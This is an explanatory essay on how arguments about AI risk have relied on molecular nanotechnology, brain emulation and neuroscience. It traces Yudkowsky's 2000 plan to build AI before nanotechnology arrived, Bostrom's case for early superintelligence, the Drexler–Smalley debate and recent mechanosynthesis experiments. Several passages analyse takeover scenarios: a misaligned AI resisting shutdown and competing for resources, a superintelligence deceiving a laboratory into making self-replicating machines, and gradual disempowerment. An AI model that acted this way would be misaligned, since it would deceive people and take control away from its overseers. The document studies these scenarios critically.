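# How AI safety arguments have relied on nanotechnology, brain emulation and neuroscience

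## What part can an unbuilt technology play in an argument about AI risk?

Many researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Since the 1990s, their arguments have often drawn on other technologies that nobody had yet built, chiefly molecular nanotechnology, whole brain emulation and a working understanding of the brain. Each is an enabling technology, meaning a technology other than AI that an argument about AI needs, or uses as an example, to reach its conclusion. Some of these arguments fail without their enabling technology, while others hardly change. To tell which is which, a reader needs to know the basic case for AI risk, roughly what the technologies are, and how to identify what a technology contributes to an argument.

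### The basic argument

AI systems may become far more capable than people and may pursue aims that people did not intend. If people then try to stop them, the systems may be able to prevail. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce this argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

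The usual assumption about capability is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Cappelen and colleagues think the argument doesn't require this, because millions of AI systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy.

The worry about aims arises because developers train AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their goals line by line, so a system can learn something other than what its developers meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

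The standard argument for how a misaligned AI could prevail over people starts from the premise that more power, more resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates. A misaligned system would then have reason to resist shutdown and compete with people for resources, and if it were far more capable than they are, it would probably win. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued roughly this way.

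The feared outcome may be disempowerment, meaning humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. This could happen without a fight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts it as loss of control both when AI systems actively undermine human control and when people passively give it up.

All of this is disputed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) collected gaps in the argument. For example, AI systems might be useful without being single-minded, and aims that differ only slightly from human ones might not do great harm. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that loss of control is the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence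 in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero. As of August 2026, the Singapore Consensus found evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities involved in a loss of control, but no evidence that current systems could cause a full one.

Nanotechnology, brain emulation and neuroscience are not part of those steps. They enter the argument when someone asks how the AI would win, when it will arrive, or what might make it safe.

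### The three technologies

Molecular nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, is the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules one at a time. The machines would make chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, a process called mechanosynthesis, whereas in ordinary chemistry the molecules meet at random in a liquid or gas. Many proposals add self-replication, a machine's ability to build copies of itself from available materials, because factories that can make other factories could multiply very fast. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy investigated a closely related idea, atomically precise manufacturing. Proponents expected it to offer capabilities including very powerful computers, very stiff materials and the fast assembly of large objects from raw materials. The word "nanotechnology" also covers the fine powders and coatings that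 industry already uses, which play no part in the arguments about AI. Open Philanthropy knew of arguments linking molecular nanotechnology to global catastrophe, but of none linking other kinds to it.

Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, means running a model of a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any method that works, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there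 was none. To make an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain and then, after death, slice and image it to map its connectome, the complete set of neurons and the connections between them. They would then fit a computer model to both sets of data.

Neuroscience already exists, but it has not produced a result that some people hoped for, an understanding of how the brain perceives, remembers and decides that is good enough for engineers to use. Emulation might not require this understanding, since a technician with a good enough scan might run a copy of a brain without knowing why it worked. An engineer who had the understanding could build a thinking machine without copying anyone's brain. A wiring map does not provide the understanding by itself, since Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure among the unsolved problems. Forecasters also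 use neuroscience more modestly, as a source of numbers. The biological anchors method estimates the computation needed for advanced AI from quantities in biology, such as the amount of processing a human brain does.

### Four parts for an unbuilt technology

An enabling technology can enter an argument as a rival danger that AI is needed to prevent. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that if superintelligence arrived before advanced nanotechnology, it might prevent the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) expresses a more general hope that safe and powerful AI could automate preventive measures against other catastrophes. In such arguments, the rival danger is a reason to develop AI quickly. That reason weakens if the rival danger turns out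 to be remote, but whatever danger AI itself poses is unchanged.

In other arguments, the technology gives AI a way to act on the physical world. A superintelligence that exists only as software might, for example, design self-replicating molecular machines and pay a laboratory to make the first of them. The argument includes the technology because a system that can only compute and send messages needs some way to carry out its plans physically. Without it, the AI loses one way of acting but may have others.

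Other arguments use the technology to forecast when AI will arrive, treating it either as a path to AI or as a measure of how far off AI is. In the first kind, machines of human ability will exist once scanners and computers are good enough to run a human brain, however little progress programmers have made. In the second, a forecaster estimates how much computation a brain performs and works out when computers of that power will be affordable. If the path is blocked or the measure is wrong, the forecast date loses its support, but AI may still arrive by another method, earlier or later than forecast. The language models of the 2020s, for example, learned from text and other data and were not copied from a scanned brain.

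Finally, the technology can be a remedy that would make AI safer. Zanichelli and colleagues report a hope that brain emulation will lead to AI with an architecture like our own, which might make it easier to align with human values. If a remedy that someone was counting on fails to arrive, AI looks more dangerous, whereas the loss of a means of attack makes it look less dangerous. A disappointed hope for nanotechnology or emulation therefore does not always support the sceptics about AI risk.

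The same technology can play several parts, depending on the argument. Some arguments have treated nanotechnology as a separate danger that AI would save us from, and others as a weapon that AI would use against us. In the hope that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, emulation is both a path and a remedy. So we can't say whether AI risk depends on nanotechnology until we specify the argument.

### Necessary premise or illustration

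A technology is a necessary premise in an argument if the conclusion fails without it, and an illustration if the same conclusion can be reached in other ways. A reader can tell which it is by removing the technology from the argument and seeing what conclusion still follows.

1. A company builds a superintelligence whose aims conflict with human survival.
2. The superintelligence designs molecular machines that copy themselves, and tricks a laboratory into making the first one.
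3. Within a week the copies have overwhelmed every defence.
4. Therefore humanity loses control of its future within a week, and without warning.

Without the molecular machines, step 1 still holds, step 2 leaves only a very capable system that can deceive a laboratory, and step 3 is gone. The conclusion's two claims are affected differently. "Within a week, and without warning" rested only on the fast-copying machines, so they were a necessary premise for that claim. "Humanity loses control of its future" might still follow if the system could get there some other way, such as by earning money and taking over decisions that people hand to it, year after year. The machines were an illustration for that claim. The difference matters in practice because a slow loss of control leaves people time to notice and respond.

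Grace's outline of the basic case has the same structure. Its last step depends on at least one of two claims. The first is that superhuman AI would destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps by being extremely good at designing technology or at strategic scheming. The second is that AI would gradually gather power and resources until it controlled the future. Showing that no AI could invent a decisive new technology would weaken the first claim but not the second.

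A weakness of the check is that it is easy to assume the other route exists. Someone has to name and defend that route, and it must not depend on a second unbuilt technology. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. An argument that replaced nanotechnology with mirror bacteria would still depend on something nobody has built.

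Some authors do not specify how AI would destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues state in a footnote that they will not weigh destruction by military weapons against destruction by an engineered virus, by gradual economic disempowerment or by some other means, so their argument does not depend on any particular technology. But they define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Their first premise therefore assumes that some effective means exists, which a reader can easily miss. This is a legitimate way to set out an argument, but a sceptic about every proposed means will reject the first premise, and reasoning about the AI's goals will not answer that objection.

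Nielsen's essay has a similar structure. It works through a scenario in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a lethal airborne virus, and Nielsen warns that the scenario is meant to show how objections and replies go, not to convince anyone. The virus is an illustration, and so are the mirror bacteria. But the wider argument does need there to be some cheap, easily made means of mass destruction yet to be discovered. That premise fails only if every candidate is ruled out, but each one ruled out still weakens the argument, by an amount that depends on how much less probable the premise becomes.

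Even if illustrations are dispensable, authors include them because people keep asking how AI could cause a catastrophe. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote out stories in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans, mainly to answer the question "But how?" that they kept hearing in policy debates. They sort the stories by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself, rather than by the weapon used.

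A vivid example can also do harm. Nielsen thinks many people find the rogue-AI scenario implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk. Similarly, a reader who finds self-replicating machines absurd may reject the whole argument, even if the author offered them as one possibility among several. But if a story is frightening only because the machines copy themselves in hours, an author misleads readers by calling them just an example after a chemist objects.

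### What it means that a technology "did not arrive"

Some early writers on AI gave dates for molecular nanotechnology that have passed. Saying that molecular nanotechnology or brain emulation "did not arrive" means that it did not appear in the form and by the dates those writers predicted. Readers can check much of this claim by seeing whether the dates have passed. A missed date does not prove that a technology is impossible, which is a question for physics and chemistry, or that it will never arrive, which is a further forecast.

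Research on mechanosynthesis shows how far a demonstrated step can be from a finished technology. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope to press pairs of carbon atoms onto chosen spots on a silicon surface. The basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). They drew an X out of nine such pairs and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. This showed that carbon can be placed mechanically, but the work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero and its largest pattern held 18 carbon atoms, which is a very long way from a factory that can build another factory.

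Brain emulation is in a similar position. Researchers have complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, but the largest piece of human brain they have imaged in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

How much a missed date matters depends on the technology's role in the argument. A delay of decades seriously weakens the argument that humanity must hurry to build AI before nanotechnology arrives. It matters less to the argument that a future superintelligence would use nanotechnology, because there the AI is supposed to do the engineering that people have not managed. Slow human progress is still some evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not show how hard the problem would be for a much better engineer.

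## How did fear of nanotechnology shape the first AI safety plans?

Fear of nanotechnology made some of the first people who planned for superintelligence want it as soon as possible. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky was aiming to build superhuman AI by 2010 because he expected nanotechnological weapons to wipe out humanity otherwise. Soon afterwards, Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky now holds that building superhuman AI would lead to loss of control by default.

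### From grey goo to nanotechnological war

In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. In this scenario, known as "grey goo", machines that can copy themselves from ordinary organic matter escape into the wild, usually by accident.

Drexler later played down the risk of such an accident. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported on a paper in which he accepted that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the organisation he founded, called the fear of grey goo "overactive".

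But the people who wanted AI first were mainly afraid of war, and a safer factory design does not stop an attacker who wants replicators. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against one, so everyone would be vulnerable for a time. Replicators would not require rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can find, as nuclear weapons do. He also cited an argument that rival states with molecular manufacturing would have strong reasons to keep building weapons and to strike first in a crisis.

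In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to a wide audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics, and proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous research. Yudkowsky had published the opposite proposal three months earlier.

### A plan to build AI by 2010

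Yudkowsky had already given dates in March 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to transform the human condition through technology. A subscriber writing as den Otter (1999) quoted them in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* to dispute them. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it". He expected nanotechnological war before 2015, and thought 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself to superhuman level. His most optimistic date for his own AI project to succeed was 2006, three years after the earliest date he gave for war.

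*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out how to reverse that order. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He proposed to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gained each time for the next redesign. He wrote that to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology". Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan to the list on 1 January, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010. The plan itself described 2005 as preferable.

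He explained in an appendix how he had chosen the target. He estimated when each technology would arrive, assuming that progress continued at its current rate and that none of the other technologies arrived first and sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and adjusted it for other guesses and later news. This gave a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and new investment. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

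At the current rate, AI would arrive about ten years too late. Yudkowsky thought it could still arrive in time because money and effort could speed it up, whereas uploading was too far behind and harder to accelerate. He based the 2010 deadline on nanotechnology and said it was not the most likely date for AI. He acknowledged that both technologies might develop more slowly, but did not think anyone could count on having until 2020.

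This was a weak basis for such an urgent plan. The nanotechnology date came from a few guesses, the most prominent by the field's leading advocate. Yudkowsky also admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what people could do with it at each stage. He still projected that the world would be destroyed if nobody intervened.

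The deadline affected almost everything else in the plan. Yudkowsky doubted that a private team could work fast enough, so he proposed releasing the basic AI design as open-source software and building an industry around it. Companies would adopt the AI because it made programming cheaper, and their money and volunteers would then improve it. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI development, or to evade it if it passed. If American laws became too inconvenient, the open-source project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He also thought supporters could not be "picky" about which kind of superhuman intelligence came first, because quarrels between supporters of AI and supporters of uploading would slow both and make nanotechnological war more likely.

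The longest section listed in the plan's table of contents covers what to do if nanotechnology comes first. Yudkowsky's first priority in that case was to keep some humans alive, most likely in self-sustaining space stations. Engineers would design as much of the stations as possible in advance, to shorten the time between the invention of nanotechnology and the launch.

Yudkowsky's preferred response, however, was to use nanotechnology to finish the AI. Programmers would design a seed AI in advance that was too inefficient for existing machines, then run it on the much more powerful computers he expected nanotechnology to make possible. In this part of the plan, nanotechnology was both the danger and a means of building AI. If the AI could not be ready, people might attach tiny devices to someone's neurons to make that person intelligent enough to write it. But Yudkowsky recognized that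 devices safe enough to work inside a body would probably arrive later than weapons that worked in the open air. He also considered a project to preserve knowledge of AI through a nuclear war, so that the survivors might develop AI first the next time.

After the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that a private research team, rather than an open-source community, would design the seed AI. He attributed the changes mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, which might need fewer resources than he had thought. He did not mention any change in his view of nanotechnology, and he kept the old plan as a fallback.

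### Why hurry if AI might also be hostile?

In a passage quoted by Billy Brown (1999) in the same mailing-list thread, Yudkowsky called the way a superhuman AI would treat humanity a "fifty-fifty coinflip". But he thought this chance of a good outcome was about ten times larger than the chance of all other happy outcomes put together. Replying to den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) concluded that people should create a superhuman AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of whether it was more likely to be hostile or benevolent. He argued that such an AI, unlike grey goo, might choose to spare people.

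Yudkowsky (1999) also believed that humanity could not simply wait. He wrote in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians* that only two outcomes were stable, because until somebody created a superhuman intelligence, there would always be a risk that somebody else would destroy the planet.

A simplified calculation shows how much this argument depended on the nanotechnology deadline. Suppose that an AI built in a hurry would certainly arrive before any war and would have Yudkowsky's 50 per cent chance of turning out well. Suppose also, for illustration, that ten more years of careful work would raise that chance to 80 per cent. If nanotechnology had a 70 per cent chance of destroying humanity during those ten years, waiting would give a good outcome with probability 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, which is about half the chance from hurrying. If the risk of destruction were 5 per cent, waiting would give 0.95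 × 0.8, or 76 per cent, and would be the better choice. The two choices are equally good when the risk is 37.5 per cent.

With these numbers, hurrying is justified only if the danger from nanotechnology is large and comes early. The result also depends on how much the extra care improves the odds. If ten years of work left them at 50 per cent, even a tiny risk from nanotechnology would favour speed. Yudkowsky's coin flip was such a case, because he accepted the odds and did not treat them as something designers could improve.

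Other subscribers disputed the premises on several grounds. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of nanotechnology and underestimated that of superhuman intelligence, and compared the first to "monkeys with fancy toys" and the second to God. He proposed to escape to Mars and delay superintelligence until he could become superhuman himself, a plan that offered little to anyone else.

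Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving new technologies without early AI, but still wanted faster progress because more people would die the longer humanity took to reach "practical immortality". This reason for speed does not depend on a nanotechnology deadline. It is much weaker if AI might kill everybody, but Brown saw little chance of that.

Lyle Burkhead, another subscriber, thought the whole discussion had lost touch with reality. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that nothing protects humanity from its own mistakes. He argued that Earth's destruction obviously had at least a 1 per cent chance, and asked why the chance should not be 10, 70 or 95 per cent. This shows that a high figure is possible, but gives no reason to believe it or to expect the war before 2015.

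### Bostrom's case for superintelligence first

Bostrom gave the argument a more academic form in a 2002 paper, which defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed the sudden disasters that might do this roughly in order of probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and accidental grey goo sixth.

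Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. AI also played a larger part in his thinking than the order suggests, since "flawed superintelligence" appears again in a separate list of futures in which something survives but most of what is valuable is lost.

Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a commercially valuable technology that required no rare materials or large factories. A single breach of a ban could be fatal if somebody released a replicator. He instead proposed "differential technological development", which meant influencing the order in which technologies arrived by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

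He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, so it would lose little by facing them early. A superintelligence could also advise on policy and accelerate work on nanotechnology, shortening the gap between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, and some people might think uploading a better route to superintelligence than AI.

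This argument depends on people losing little by facing superintelligence early. If later generations would know better how to control it, early arrival has a disadvantage that Bostrom did not count. Superintelligence would also help with defence only if it did what its makers wanted, and his fourth-ranked disaster was a superintelligence that does not. But his case was broader than Yudkowsky's, because a safe superintelligence would help against many dangers. Without nanotechnology, his case for building it is less urgent but still partly holds.

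Six years later, specialists still took nanotechnological weapons as seriously as AI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal survey of participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, most of them academics. It asked for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers included these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
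|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants gave AI and nanotechnological weapons the same median probability of causing extinction, but they seem to have pictured different kinds of disaster. For AI, the median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, as though a catastrophe on that scale would leave no survivors. For nanotechnological weapons, they thought a war that killed millions was much more likely than one that killed everybody. Their median for extinction from a nanotechnology accident was a tenth of that for the weapons, which fits Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's view that grey goo was the lesser problem.

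The figures show what one small community believed and are poor evidence about the risks. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do, and this conference included talks on AI and molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. Participants were also asked what policymakers should do about technologies such as nanotechnology and AI. Some wanted to avoid funding them, while others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands.

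### How the deadline disappeared

Yudkowsky gave the deadline less weight over several years, and his view of AI began to change well before most of his dates had passed. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long work on the design features needed to make an AI benevolent. If good design can make an AI safer, rushing the project gives up some of that safety. Anyone arguing for speed then has to show that nanotechnology is dangerous enough to justify the loss.

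By the end of 2004, Yudkowsky had rejected one of his earlier beliefs. He wrote in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. This fits poorly with the coin flip of 1999, so his views had probably varied. But neither belief gives a designer much reason to slow down, because extra care would not change how the AI turned out under either.

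On his personal website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". This covers the plan and the mailing-list estimates, but it is too general to show whether he gave up the nanotechnology dates because he had changed his mind about nanotechnology or about AI. No nanotechnological war had happened by 2003, the earliest year estimated for one, by the 2010 target, or by the outer limit of 2015.

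Nanotechnology remained on lists of dangers after Yudkowsky stopped basing his timetable on it. Bostrom (2009) still counted molecular nanotechnology among the sources of the century's most severe risks, because it might enable weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs. But a danger expected at some point in the century was not a reason to set a deadline of 2010.

Yudkowsky's practical advice eventually reversed. In 2000 he wanted to build superhuman AI within ten years and was willing to evade laws that got in the way. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Without the nanotechnology deadline, he no longer had his main reason for accepting a gamble on AI that he already considered as risky as a coin toss. That cannot explain the whole change, because someone who still thought AI was benevolent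 by nature would have no reason to want a halt.

The worry about AI itself never depended on the deadline. In the 1999 thread, Brown doubted that a superhuman AI would care about anything as ordinary as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) replied that if the AI would be even slightly better off with the atoms that people are made of, everyone could die unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical. His 2002 entry on badly programmed superintelligence describes a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device. Neither example assumes that nanotechnology will arrive by a certain date or that anyone will fight a war with it, but both assume that the AI could rearrange matter on a vast scale. Brown had taken for granted that the AI would master nanotechnology almost at once.

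## What became of molecular manufacturing?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about the kind of nanotechnology Eric Drexler proposed, which nobody has built in the 40 years since his book *Engines of Creation*. Researchers can now place a few carbon atoms in chosen positions on a very cold silicon surface, and they can design new proteins on a computer. But no machine makes useful goods by positioning molecules, and none is close to copying itself. The reason nobody has built this technology matters for AI risk, because a superintelligence could overcome a shortage of money or a poor research plan more easily than a law of physics.

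### Drexler's design

In 1986 Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny devices that could build a vast range of things, including more assemblers. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a more cautious design, a factory that would fit on a desk. He summarised this design in an exchange of letters with Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

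Inside the factory, conveyors would carry small reactive molecules to computer-controlled positioning devices. Each device would push its molecule against a chosen spot on a half-built part, where the two would bond. Larger devices would join these parts into bigger ones, and so on up to products a person could hold. Chemists usually rely on differences in reactivity to get the right product, but in Drexler's factory the machinery would keep each molecule away from everything else it might react with.

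The machinery would have to be stiff, because molecules shake at room temperature and a soft arm would miss its target. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), Drexler puts the required precision at about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he acknowledged that machines made of biological molecules would not be stiff enough to place small molecules accurately. His mature factories would therefore use diamond and similar solids.

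Small machines can also work fast, because their parts have less far to travel. According to Drexler, parts a million times smaller can repeat a movement a million times as often. In a 2015 example, he described molecules spaced 1 nanometre apart moving at 10 centimetres a second, which would allow 100 million reactions a second. One factory could also make the pieces of another.

People thought nanotechnology could cause a sudden catastrophe because its machines might copy themselves. Suppose the first machine weighs one picogram (a trillionth of a gram), about as much as a bacterium, and takes an hour to copy itself. If every copy does the same, the total mass after *n* hours is 2ⁿ picograms, which is about 1 kilogram after 50 hours and 1.2 million tonnes after 80. A machine that made its own weight in goods every hour, but could not make more machines, would produce only 80 picograms in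 those 80 hours.

Growth this fast would soon meet limits. Drexler expected energy needs on the scale of those for extracting metals from ore. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, roughly what steelmaking uses, the eightieth hour would require more than 3 terawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. The doubling time matters just as much, because 80 doublings would take almost seven years if each copy took a month instead of an hour.

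### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), did not believe assemblers were possible. He also campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and feared that talk of the technology's dangers would reduce public support for the programme.

In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that an assembler would need a finger to control each atom in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they are made of atoms too, and too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. The Foresight Institute's defence of Drexler quotes Smalley's phrase "magic fingers" for what it would take to put every atom in its place.

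Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that none of his designs had such fingers. He proposed to position whole molecules, not single atoms. Smalley answered that a larger building block has more atoms to control, so it would need even more fingers. Drexler responded that atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them. He had the stronger argument here, since chemists routinely make specific molecules without gripping each atom.

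Drexler had also mentioned that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, work without fingers. Smalley took this as an admission that assemblers would need enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so such an assembler could not make anything unstable in water, nor a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. Without water, he argued, Drexler would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could take the place of a surrounding liquid, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods.

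Smalley also asked how a self-copying machine would detect and replace a damaged tool. Drexler treated this as a routine problem that engineers handle in factories and computers with spare parts and margins for error. He named the right methods, but nobody had measured how often the reactions would go wrong, so nobody knew whether those methods would be enough.

Smalley made his best objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, he argued, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide them. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". Drexler had already said that a designer who got the wrong product should change the conditions or aim for a different product. Only experiments could show how many usable reactions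 this would leave.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review, and the US National Academies soon carried out something close to one. A 2003 law required a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules drift together into a structure without anything steering them. The Academies' committee concluded that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, then considered factories like Drexler's.

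*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review, reports that the committee found these ideas hard to evaluate. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated. The committee thought nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could perform, or their error rates, speed or energy efficiency. Engineers could model the tools on a computer, but building them would require other tools that did not exist, and a model of a stable structure does not show how to make it.

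The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. Drexler later called the recommendations favourable, but the committee did not endorse his claims about what the factories would achieve.

### What the experiments have achieved

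Most of the relevant experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a fine metal tip so close to a surface that a small electric current crosses the gap, and changes in the current show where the atoms are. The tip can also move atoms. Researchers first positioned atoms this way around 1990, using xenon, which sticks only weakly to the nickel surface they placed it on.

Researchers took longer to learn to manipulate atoms held by stronger bonds. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to remove selected hydrogen atoms, so that other chemicals could react at the bare spots. In 2000 another team used a tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. By 2004, according to the National Research Council, Australian researchers had used the hydrogen method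 to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) recount in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that this method has since produced single-atom transistors. But the added atoms arrive in gas molecules that land at random angles, and exact placement has worked for only a few elements. Metal tips have another drawback for Drexler's purposes, because researchers often don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

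Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, a sister company of the banknote printer Canadian Bank Note Company. In 2019 the two companies had a C$220 million project to make products with atomic precision on a commercial scale, including security features that forgers could not copy. The government contributed C$40 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Henderson (2019) reported in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that the project was to last five years.

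The company's researchers reverse the usual arrangement of the microscope. They attach tall molecules to a surface, each standing on three legs with a pair of carbon atoms at the top, and move a flat silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a tip of known shape, so the researchers can see the probe's atoms, and also as the tool that reacts with the probe. An iodine atom caps the molecule's reactive end until the researchers remove it with a voltage. They then turn the voltage off, bring the molecule and probe together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, and check for a change after each step. Barrera and colleagues pulled off single hydrogen atoms this way in 27 of 28 attempts.

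Cowie and colleagues, who placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, also tested the steps in sequence. They built two four-atom chains side by side in four operations, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 70 per cent of the time. That is impressive for a new kind of chemistry, but far too unreliable for a large product. Even at 97 per cent per step, a 1,000-step sequence would have less than one chance in a trillion of finishing without a mistake, so a builder would have to find and repair errors along the way.

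*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports a first step towards such repairs. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The chemists then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which should hold the pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above. The chemists used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. In another test, they spotted a stray silicon atom and removed it.

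These results weaken Smalley's case. A simple mechanical movement can direct a reaction in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and chemists can change the outcome by redesigning the tool. *Mechanosynthesis* (2026), an article for supporters of cryonics, concludes that the "fingers" problems were design problems, not fundamental barriers. Its readers have a stake in the answer because they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but the conclusion is fair for the reactions tested so far.

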